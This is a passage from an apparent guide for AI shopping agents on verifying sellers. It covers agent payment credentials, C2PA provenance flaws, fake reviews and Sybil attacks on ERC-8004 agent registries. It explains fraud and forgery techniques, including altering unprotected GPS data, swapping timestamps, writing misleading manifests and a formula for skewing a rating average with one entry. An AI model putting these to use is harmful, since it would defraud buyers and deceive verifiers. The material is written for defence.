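A mandate also doesn't establish who runs the agent. Eco, a payments company, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as the complement to mandates, because it adds the agent's signed identity to the headers of the web requests the agent sends to a shop. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens to use in place of card numbers. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, warns that these efforts could become incompatible without a shared standard.

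Most of the new payment schemes help the shop verify the buyer's agent, probably because shops need to distinguish paying agents from other bots and card companies have to deal with disputed charges. They give the buyer's agent less evidence about the shop. In UCP, a shopping protocol compatible with AP2, the shop's signed checkout commits it to the price and terms. That commitment is useful, but it doesn't show that the shop is honest, because a fraudster would sign it too.

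| Scheme | What it shows | Who proves it to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer credential in W3C format | The manufacturer vouches for the shop | Shop to buyer's agent | Final standard, use depends on the manufacturer |
| EU qualified website certificate | Legal entity behind a domain | Shop to buyer's agent | In use, optional for shops |
| vLEI | Legal entity and its representatives | Either side to the other | In use, mainly outside retail |
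| European Business Wallet | Official company documents | Either side to the other | Proposed in 2025 |
| Signed A2A card | The key's owner approved this card | Hired agent to hiring agent | Available, optional |
| AP2 mandates | The user authorised the purchase | Buyer's agent to shop and payment firms | Published specification, version 0.2 |
| AP2 signed checkout | The shop offered these terms | Shop to buyer's agent | Published specification, version 0.2 |
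| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | The network recognises the agent | Buyer's agent to shop | Live purchases since 2025 |

### X's blue check

An issuer can change what its credential means without changing how it looks. Twitter used to give a blue check to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022, it began selling the same symbol for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought a check for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

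Impersonators had once needed to deceive Twitter's staff to get a verified badge, but now they could buy one for $8. Many users still thought the badge meant that Twitter had checked the account holder's identity. Because an impersonator could buy it as easily as an honest business could, its likelihood ratio as evidence of identity fell close to one.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned the blue check. The Commission found that X deceived users by letting anyone pay for "verified" status without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have done so.

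An AI agent may be especially likely to mistake a blue check for proof of identity, because its model has probably learned from years of text in which a blue check meant a confirmed identity. The agent should look up what an issuer checks today and what the credential costs. It should do the same for a marketplace's "verified seller" badge, which might mean that someone visited the seller's premises or only that the seller has a working email address.

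### Identity without good conduct

The main objection to all these schemes is that they certify identity, not conduct. The director who took 200 orders before closing the espresso shop could have held a vLEI, a qualified certificate and a valid dealer credential and still kept the $80,000. A credential can also make matters worse if an agent stops looking for other evidence once it sees a valid signature.

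Defenders of credentials reply that a party who can be traced has a reason to behave, because it can be sued or excluded. This deterrent depends on somebody acting. A buyer who has lost $400 will rarely sue, especially in another country, and a company in liquidation may have nothing left to pay. A marketplace, card network or insolvency official dealing with all 200 buyers has more reason to pursue the director. Being named in those proceedings harms a director who wants to run another business.

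Some credentials also discourage cheating because the issuer can revoke them. If the manufacturer revoked Alder Coffee's dealership, the firm would lose its future sales of that brand. An agent can reasonably give the dealership more weight than a certificate that merely repeats the company register, provided the manufacturer is known to act on complaints. The agent should give it much less weight if there are signs that the shop is about to close.

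### Proof of personhood

Excluding an offender fails if they can come back under another name. Companies are cheap to register, so a credential for a company does little to prevent this. Proof of personhood is meant to limit the number of identities by giving each person at most one credential.

The best-known private scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks the resulting code against those of people already enrolled. The person can then prove to a website that they have enrolled without giving a name. Each site receives a different code for that person, which stays the same on every visit, so a site can ban them but sites can't easily combine their records. The proof shows only that somebody enrolled at some point, so the current user could be an agent using the credential on its owner's behalf.

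To stop people enrolling twice, the issuer has to compare something hard to change, such as a physical trait or an official document. Iris scans carry a risk because nobody can replace an iris if the data leak. In 2024 the data protection authorities of Spain and Hong Kong both ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting iris data. Government identity documents avoid the scan but create another risk. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, from W3C's Technical Architecture Group, warns that government-issued credentials on the web could do great harm to privacy. A site that can easily ask for legal identity may start asking for it even when it doesn't need it.

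People can also sell their credentials. In 2023 Worldcoin acknowledged several hundred cases in which people had been induced to enrol and their identity had gone to somebody else's app. A fraudster can then get around the limit on identities by buying more. If a rented identity cost $30 (an invented figure), the 300 fake customers who praise the espresso shop would cost $9,000. That would deter a fraudster who hoped to steal $400 from each of ten buyers, but not one who expected 50 such orders, which would bring in $20,000. Proof of personhood is therefore most useful where each extra identity is worth little to a cheat.

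### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

All the signed credentials described here depend on nobody being able to produce a signature without the private key. That has become less certain for some algorithms. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so replacing faulty software would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

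The findings do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards and wants organisations to adopt them much faster. US security agencies had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes them as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat".

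Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considers RSA, an older method, and the larger P-384 curve possible stopgaps. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its approved list isn't necessarily insecure. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

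Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate issuers' keys that use one of these curves, the 256-bit P-256, from 15 March 2027, according to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). This fits Valsorda's inference, although Google may simply be cautious. Some honest shops will probably miss the deadline, so an agent should not treat a browser warning on a shop's site that spring as proof of fraud.

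If Valsorda is right, agent credentials need to change too. The sample code in Ghumare's guide signs A2A cards with ES256, which uses P-256. An attacker who could work out an issuer's private key from its public key could sign any statement in the issuer's name and pass the signature check. Even if the espresso manufacturer adopted a safer key, an agent that still accepted the old one would accept forgeries made with it. Valsorda says that authentication in general is secure only when the verifier no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

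There is still time to replace keys before most purchases are at risk, because a forged signature can only deceive someone who checks it after an attack becomes practical. Encrypted messages are more exposed, since an eavesdropper can store them today and read them once the attack works. Old signed contracts and receipts are also at risk, because a forger could later produce a backdated one. A trusted record of when the original existed, protected by safer cryptography, would help settle disputes over which is real.

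Signatures are still worth checking. The announcement reports no forged credentials, and someone who wants to steal $400 with a fake espresso shop has far cheaper methods. But an attacker who broke an issuer's key could forge credentials that every verifier trusting that key would accept, and so could gain much more than the value of one purchase. The agent's software should record which algorithm protects each credential and switch to post-quantum signatures as issuers offer them. Until then, it should also confirm the details of any large payment by a route that doesn't depend on the same key, such as a call to a number from an old invoice.

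## Checking where documents, photos and recordings came from

An espresso shop without a dealer credential may instead offer the agent evidence such as a photograph of boxed machines in its stockroom or the importer's invoice for them. Both are easy to fake, but the agent may be able to check their provenance, meaning each file's recorded origin and editing history. C2PA is the main standard for recording provenance. It can help when a file carries a signed record and the agent has reason to trust the signer, but most files have no such record, and researchers have found serious flaws in how software checks the records that do exist.

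### When a file's origin matters

The agent doesn't need to investigate every picture. Honest dealers often use the manufacturer's product photographs, so the agent can learn little about the espresso shop from its picture of the machine, even if the picture's origin is well documented. The stockroom photograph deserves more attention because the shop offers it as evidence that it can deliver. A seller's photograph of a particular second-hand machine also deserves more attention.

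A person hiring an illustrator needs to know whether the applicant drew the pictures in the portfolio. A firm that receives a voice message with new bank details that seems to come from a supplier's director needs to know whether the director recorded it. After a sale, the seller may have to check the buyer's evidence, as when a customer sends a photograph of a dented espresso machine and the shop's agent must decide whether to refund $400.

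An agent can usually check an invoice or certificate better by calling the organisation that supposedly issued it, using an independently sourced number, than by analysing the file. Photographs and recordings are harder to check because there may be nobody to ask except the person who sent them.

### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its standard, promoted as Content Credentials, lets a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attach a signed history to a file. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in. The standard covers images, audio, video, PDFs and Office files, but not ordinary text pasted into a message.

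The signed history has four parts:

- An assertion is a single statement about the file, for example that a camera captured it or that somebody cropped it.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and names the software that assembled them.
- The signature covers the claim. The camera, program or company makes it with a private key.
- The manifest is the package containing the assertions, the claim and the signature. A file that passes through several programs can collect several manifests.

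The manifest also has to identify the file it describes, or a cheat could attach a genuine manifest to a different picture. A hard binding identifies the file with a cryptographic hash of its bytes. The hash no longer matches after any change to a protected byte, even a harmless one such as saving the picture as a smaller file that looks identical.

A soft binding tolerates such changes. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny alterations to the pixels or sound that only software can detect. It usually carries an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. The other kind is a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a simplified version of the picture, so similar pictures produce the same code. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, but two unrelated pictures can share one, by accident or because an attacker arranged it.

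*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence. In those, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Without that exact match, a watermark or fingerprint suggests where a file came from but cannot show that nobody has edited it since. The researchers reported these limits even though they work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

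### Validating a file

As with a dealer credential, ordinary code should do the validation, in roughly these steps:

1. Look for a manifest in the file. If there is none, look for a watermark that leads to a stored copy.
2. Check the signature on the claim, and check each assertion against its hash in the claim.
3. Check that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.
4. Check when the signer made the signature. Certificates expire, so a signer can ask an independent timestamp authority to sign a statement that the signature existed at a given moment. A validator can then accept the signature after the certificate has expired.
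5. Check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
6. Compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.
7. Read the assertions. They may state openly that an AI model made the picture, which a program that reports only "valid" would hide.

C2PA started a conformance programme in 2025 to certify the products that create and check manifests and the companies that issue certificates. Since version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) dates to 5 January, certificates can also indicate how secure the signing device or software is. Young and colleagues want validators to use this information, because an attacker can tamper with a camera or a laptop more easily than with a guarded data centre. They argue that a conventional offline camera can't support high confidence unless it keeps its keys in a protected part of its hardware.

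The trust list may not lead the agent to a person, because C2PA's trust model allows the signer to be a device, a service, a pseudonym or someone completely anonymous. A valid signature on the stockroom photograph might therefore show which model of phone took it without indicating whose phone it was.

### Flaws in the standard and its validators

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA standard, its conformance programme and several programs that check manifests. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They concluded that C2PA achieves neither of its two stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the protected parts of the file. They advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or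 legal evidence.

Golaszewski and colleagues' most serious finding is that validators can conform to the standard without checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, so a thief can go on signing with a stolen key after the theft is known. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, yet the only method it permits is to ask the issuer about one certificate at a time. They point out that downloading the full list of revoked certificates would reveal much less, but the standard forbids it.

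C2PA's design offers a partial substitute. According to C2PA, the signer can obtain proof of the certificate's status when it creates the manifest, and the manifest remains checkable even if the issuer later revokes the certificate. This makes sense for a genuine photograph taken before a key was stolen, but it helps much less if the camera was insecure all along and nobody had noticed.

In 2025 Adam Horshack demonstrated that the Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate that November. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues ran the image through two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled in August 2026, according to *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), a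 post on the fan site Nikon Rumors.

The case shows why an agent needs its own revocation check. If that check fails, the agent can no longer treat the camera's signature as evidence, but the failure doesn't prove fraud, because an honest photographer who used the same camera model may now have pictures with a revoked certificate.

Timestamps have a different weakness. The signature protects the file and the timestamp protects the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues found this through formal analysis, which involves describing a protocol mathematically and using software to explore what an attacker could do. They showed that the program that signs a file and the program that checks it can end up with different times for the same signature.

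If someone replaces a signed photograph's timestamp with a new one from an honest timestamp authority, the new one can only be later than the original, because the authority stamps the current time. A customer might do this to make an old photograph of a dented machine look as though it was signed last week. The shop's agent should therefore treat a timestamp as evidence only that the signature existed by that date, and look elsewhere for evidence that the damage is recent. Golaszewski and colleagues propose preventing the substitution by including time evidence in the signed data.

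Some parts of a file are unprotected because the standard lets a signer exclude a region from the hash, so that a photographer can later delete private details such as a location. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the excluded region held the GPS coordinates. The researchers changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. An agent that used the location to confirm that a stockroom was at the shop's registered address would have been fooled, despite checking the signature correctly.

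Validators also gave contradictory results more generally, sometimes about whether an image was AI-generated. This is partly because manifests omit information such as the version of the standard, and the rules leave validators a lot of discretion. Other files stopped validating although nobody had changed them. One image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. Expired certificates explain some of these failures, which are hard to reconcile with C2PA's statement that manifests can be validated indefinitely.

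The conformance programme might have caught some of this, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and doesn't examine how the products work. Young and colleagues describe the same programme as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process. Both could be partly right, since a public register of products and issuers is useful even if nobody has tested the products thoroughly. But an agent should treat "conforming" as a statement about paperwork until the programme includes independent tests.

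C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their formal analysis covered version 2.2 and an early version of the conformance programme, so some details have probably changed since, but the revocation check remained optional in every version they reviewed.

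A fraudster trying to steal $400 probably won't bother with any of this, because a fake stockroom photograph with no manifest is easier to make, and most honest photographs have no manifest either. The flaws matter more when a signature can trigger a large payment, such as on an insurance claim. In either case, the agent's validator should not treat a file as verified if it cannot check revocation, and should ignore any information outside the protected region. If two validators give different results, the agent should treat the file as unverified until it finds out which check caused the difference.

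### Valid manifests on AI-generated images

A manifest can pass every check and still conflict with the picture's watermark. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model, embedded a watermark in each, and attached one of two manifests. One identified the image as AI-generated, while the other listed only an edit in a photo program. Both had valid signatures, because a signature protects whatever the signer wrote and the standard doesn't require the signer to mention AI.

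The researchers submitted one such image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site didn't check for the watermark. It described the image as AI-generated when the image carried the accurate manifest, and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. Both times, the only warning was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

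Their remedy is to read both the manifest and the watermark and compare them. The detector tried to recover a 256-bit code from the pixels and counted a watermark as present if at least three quarters of the bits were correct. On average, about half the bits were correct in unmarked images, as expected by chance, and 99.9 per cent in marked images. Even after cropping, compression or a simulated screenshot, the worst marked image scored 90 per cent. The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with a misleading manifest.

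The researchers got that perfect score under easier conditions than an agent would face. They chose a single, unusually robust watermark, added it themselves and knew the code they were looking for. An agent faces many generators with different watermarks, and may not have access to the detectors. A determined forger can also remove the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave only the misleading manifest, with nothing to contradict it.

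The agent also has to interpret any contradiction it finds. An honest shop might photograph a real espresso machine, use an AI tool to tidy the background, and end up with a watermark on an otherwise genuine picture. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to an authentic photograph so that a crude checker labels it synthetic. They recommend showing which part of the picture was edited. A buyer has little reason to care if AI changed the wall behind the machine, but the shop should not pay a damage claim based on a photograph in which AI changed the dent.

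### Authentic files and false claims

Suppose the stockroom photograph has a valid signature from a secure camera, the issuer is on the trust list, and there is no sign of AI. The agent can conclude that this camera signed this file and that the protected parts haven't changed. As with a dealer credential, the signature doesn't make the content true. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

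The simplest way to fake an image with a secure camera is to point it at a screen. Some manufacturers have tried to prevent this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the subject was a three-dimensional object rather than an image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video.

Sony's check would help against an invented stockroom, but the boxes in a real one might be empty or belong to a wholesaler next door. The director who planned to close the shop could have photographed forty real machines that he had no intention of shipping. The photograph is at best evidence about the shop's ability to deliver. It can make it more likely that somebody had the machines at some point, but it is almost no help in judging whether this shop will send one.

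The same gap affects portfolios and documents. An illustrator's signed file can show which program saved the picture, but not whether the drawing was copied from someone else's. A PDF invoice signed by the importer is better evidence if the agent can link the signing key to the importer, because the importer is then vouching for the figures. If the shop signed the PDF itself, the signature adds little to the shop's own word.

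### Legal duties to mark AI-generated content

The European Union and California now both require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Older systems had until 2 December 2026. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

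People and firms that use these systems have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced practical guidance for both groups. Following the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains an amendment, SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and applied at once. The act had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers nearly any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one in images, video and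 audio. The hidden label must record the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for it, which an agent can use without visiting the provider's website.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include such data.

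These laws will make marks more common on AI-generated files, but they don't make an unmarked file trustworthy. California's rule leaves out text, so a chatbot can write a fake reference letter with no mark. A forger can use an image from before the deadlines or run a modified model on their own computer. Young and colleagues say skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks, and they criticise legislators for demanding near-permanent marks that nobody can yet make. Compliance also started low. In an earlier survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues, only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent used C2PA-style labels.

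A mark shows only that someone used AI, which isn't evidence of fraud in itself. Many honest shops use AI to illustrate their product pages. The mark becomes important when the sender presents the file as a record of something that happened, such as a delivery, an injury or a dent.

### Files with no credentials

Most files have no Content Credentials, because most cameras and programs don't add them and many platforms remove them from uploaded pictures. Young and colleagues expect "no result" to remain the usual outcome until adoption grows. Suppose 5 per cent of honest shops and no fraudsters use photographs with valid credentials (both figures are invented). A missing credential is then only about 1.05 times as likely from a fraudster as from an honest shop, so it should barely change the agent's estimate. An agent that rejected unsigned photographs would turn away 95 per cent of honest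 shops for little benefit.

A missing credential means more when the agent had good reason to expect one. An insurer's app might sign every photograph customers take with it, so a claimant who sends an unsigned picture has gone around the app and should explain why. The same applies to a photographer who sends a picture without a manifest after fifty with valid ones. Otherwise, if the agent has received a screenshot or a copy from a messaging app, it can ask for the original file, which may still have its manifest. Sending the original takes an honest sender very little effort, although someone who took the picture with an ordinary phone will have nothing more to send.

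| Result | What the agent may infer | What remains open | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and trusted | A signer whose issuer is on the trust list signed this file, and its protected parts have not changed | Whether the content is true, who owns the goods in the picture, whether somebody misused the key | Check revocation and any watermark, then give the file as much weight as the signer deserves |
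| Valid but unknown signer | Somebody with this key signed the file, and its protected parts have not changed | Who that person is, since anyone can make a certificate | Treat the file as unsigned unless an independent source links the key to the firm |
| Broken | The file no longer matches its manifest, or the signature or certificate fails a check | Whether the cause was compression, expiry, revocation or tampering | Find out which check failed and ask for the original. Stop if somebody altered a material detail, such as the bank account on an invoice |
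| Absent | Very little, unless this sender normally signs | Almost everything about the file's origin | Leave the estimate nearly unchanged and look for other evidence |

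## How ratings, reviews and usage counts are faked

A photograph of a shop's stock is little evidence of how the shop treats its customers, so an agent will usually look at the shop's reputation next. Suppose the espresso shop's page shows an average of 4.8 stars from 300 reviews. If 300 real buyers wrote them, they are better evidence of intent and ability than any certificate, because they describe what the shop did with other people's money. But a shop can get the same rating without serving anyone. On the public ERC-8004 registries for AI agents, one fake rating is often enough to make an agent look excellent, and it typically costs less than six cents.

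### Self-praise

The easiest attack is for a seller to write its own reviews. On its own website, this takes only the time needed to write them, which a language model cuts to seconds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2026 that employees of TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, posed as customers and wrote several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on the company's website. The FTC also alleged that TruHeight used bots with fake profiles to comment on its own Facebook and Instagram pages.

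To fake reviews on a site it doesn't control, a seller needs accounts that appear to belong to different people, known as Sybil identities. Opening one often takes only a new email address. According to Inside Privacy, US authorities allege that a company called Premium Home Service invented local repair firms, each with an address near the customer and a local telephone number. They allege that the owners, their staff and their relatives then gave these firms five stars, and that the company employed no technicians. An agent comparing three well-rated plumbers might have reached the same company whichever it chose.

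When a business uses fake accounts to review itself, the accounts often open within the same few weeks, review only that business and then stop posting. An operator can hide this pattern by preparing accounts months ahead and having each one review a few other businesses. Repeated phrases used to be a good clue too, but a language model can easily write 300 reviews that each have a different style.

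### Douceur's argument about identities

It is difficult for a rating site to limit each person to one vote, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which protect a file by storing copies on several computers. If one party secretly runs all those computers, the copies don't protect the file. Ratings have the same weakness, because 300 reviews are only useful if they come from different people.

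A system that sees only messages cannot see who sends them. It can ask each identity to prove that it has some scarce resource, for example by solving a computing puzzle, but this fails in three ways:

1. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. Somebody with 100 times as much computing power can then pass as 100 participants.
2. Everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve it for one identity, then for the next, and so on without limit.
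3. Existing members can't safely vouch for new ones. Once a cheat has enough fake members to meet the vouching requirement, they can admit as many more as the cheat likes.

Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination". A central authority does not fully solve the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that the authority issues each party only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive, and then find and revoke stolen identities.

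A rating system can work without ensuring that each participant has only one identity, as long as fake identities cost more than they earn. As with rented proof-of-personhood credentials, the same cost may deter a small fraud but not a large one.

### Bought reviews

A seller can also pay real people with established accounts to write reviews. Typically the reviewer finds the offer in a private group, buys the product in the normal way, posts five stars and gets the money back outside the marketplace, sometimes with a commission. The marketplace marks the review as a verified purchase because the reviewer did buy the product.

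In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and colleagues observed this trade directly from March to October 2020. They found about 23 Facebook groups a day in which sellers sought Amazon reviews. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests a day each, or about 13,000 requests a day in total, although sellers may have posted many of them more than once. Research assistants picked products at random from the groups every week, for a sample of roughly 1,500. The researchers compared each product with the two that most often appeared beside it in Amazon's search results.

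This gave them direct knowledge of who was buying reviews, which most research on fake reviews lacks. Products with bought reviews tended to share reviewers because their sellers recruited from the same groups. This overlap is harder to hide than suspicious wording, since a seller would have to find reviewers who work for nobody else. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports that the reviewers interviewed belonged to between one and 25 such groups, and six on average. Three quarters of them had discovered the trade through targeted Facebook advertisements.

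Facebook removed most of those groups after Amazon sued. But *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often through Facebook.

A bought review with a verified purchase costs the seller the product, the marketplace's fee and any commission. That might be $8 for a packet of coffee filters but over $300 for an espresso machine, so such reviews are more plausible for cheap goods. A shop that never had any espresso machines to sell would probably pay for reviews on a site that doesn't require a purchase.

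### False complaints about rivals

A seller can use the same suppliers to attack a competitor. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake reviews. Some took payment, and others let developers exchange reviews. The customer specified positive or negative reviews.

Yet in their study, He and colleagues saw Amazon sellers buy only positive reviews. One likely reason is that a false complaint helps all the victim's competitors, whereas praise helps only the seller who pays for it. But when an agent has narrowed its search to two shops, the attacker gets any sale the victim loses. An agent with a fixed rule, such as rejecting every shop below four stars, is particularly easy to exploit.

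Fake negative reviews typically appear as a sudden group of one-star reviews with no order details, from accounts that praise a single competitor. The agent should look for checkable details, such as an order date or a courier's tracking number. It should not dismiss complaints only because they arrive together, since real buyers also complain at the same time when a shop stops delivering.

### Looped payments and other usage counts

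A seller can inflate its sales count by buying from its own shop. This may fool agents that trust sales counts more than star ratings because each sale involves money. For example, the seller sends $400 from one account to the shop, ships nothing, moves the money to a second account and buys again. After 100 rounds, the shop has $40,000 in recorded sales and the seller still has most of the $400.

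This costs the operator whatever the payment system keeps. A marketplace with a 10 per cent commission would take $40 a round, or $4,000 over 100 rounds, and the operator might also have to post some cheap parcels to create delivery records. On a blockchain where a transfer costs a fraction of a cent, 100 rounds can cost less than a dollar. The signs of these faked sales are money that returns to where it came from and buyers who buy from no other seller. An agent can look for them on a public blockchain, where methods that compute ratings from the whole payment graph may help, but it can't see card payments to a shop.

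Some usage counts don't involve money, such as the stars that GitHub users give to software they like. People often compare stars when choosing between similar projects. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) linked 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts to fake star campaigns. Many of the projects spread malware, so an agent that installs the most-starred package could infect its user's computer. The fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months, which is of little use to a company but long enough for a criminal who expects to lose the project soon.

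### A good record built on small sales

The hardest attack to detect uses only true reviews. Suppose a new shop sells $5 packets of filters to 200 customers, losing $1 on each, and delivers every order on time. Its good reputation has cost it $200. It then advertises an espresso machine at $400, takes 50 orders, ships nothing, keeps the $20,000 and perhaps reopens under another name. Checks on reviewers' identities and purchases would have found nothing wrong.

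A shop may be misusing its reputation if it earned its ratings on much cheaper goods than it sells now. Its average rating doesn't show this difference because a rating for a packet of filters counts as much as one for a machine. The agent should give most weight to ratings from purchases of about the same value as the one it is considering. A sudden jump in prices or orders is another warning sign, although an honest shop can also have one when it is growing.

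### The ERC-8004 study

The best evidence on reputation among AI agents comes from the ERC-8004 registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback record in these registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, from their launch (29 January 2026 on Ethereum, 3 February on the other two) to 13 May. The data also include the files that these records link to, the transaction fees, and payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource within the web request itself.

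| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
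| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before an agent can rely on it, and found that the registries' average scores met none of them:

- Commensurability means that all the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers choose their own labels and numbers, so some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. Under the label "review", some scored out of 5 and others out of 100.
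- Robustness means that a few dishonest reviewers can't move the score as far as they like. One entry was enough.
- Groundedness means that each rating comes from a real interaction that somebody can verify. At least 98.7 per cent of the records on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that x402 uses.
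- Economic soundness means that changing the score costs more than the cheat can gain by it. On Base, agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one rating.

That last comparison is rough, because $0.70 is the total an agent had been paid, not the amount a cheat could steal. It also shows how little money these ratings influence so far. The study did not examine whether anyone had lost money by relying on a fake score.

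ERC-8004's raw average was not designed as a trust score. The specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil identities, and leaves users to choose which reviewers to count, filter by label, or rely on outside services that compute better scores. But Xiong and colleagues say that the expected system for rating reviewers does not exist yet, and that filtering by label fails when people use the same label with different scales. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three chains. The design might still support a useful score, but for now an agent learns almost nothing from the raw average.

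### How one entry moves an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*. Their sum is *nm*. If an attacker adds one rating *x*, the new mean is (*nm* + *x*) / (*n* + 1). To make this equal a target *t*, the attacker submits

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could reduce its score to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9). The contract would accept this rating because it allows values as large as 10^38. Additional honest ratings wouldn't protect the agent, since the attacker could enter a proportionately larger number.

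Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 stops this trick, so the attacker may have to submit many ratings instead of one. Raising the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) additional ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 60 would need 12 more to reach 90, which would cost about three cents on Base. When only ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100 are counted, the median agent needed one rating of 100 to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

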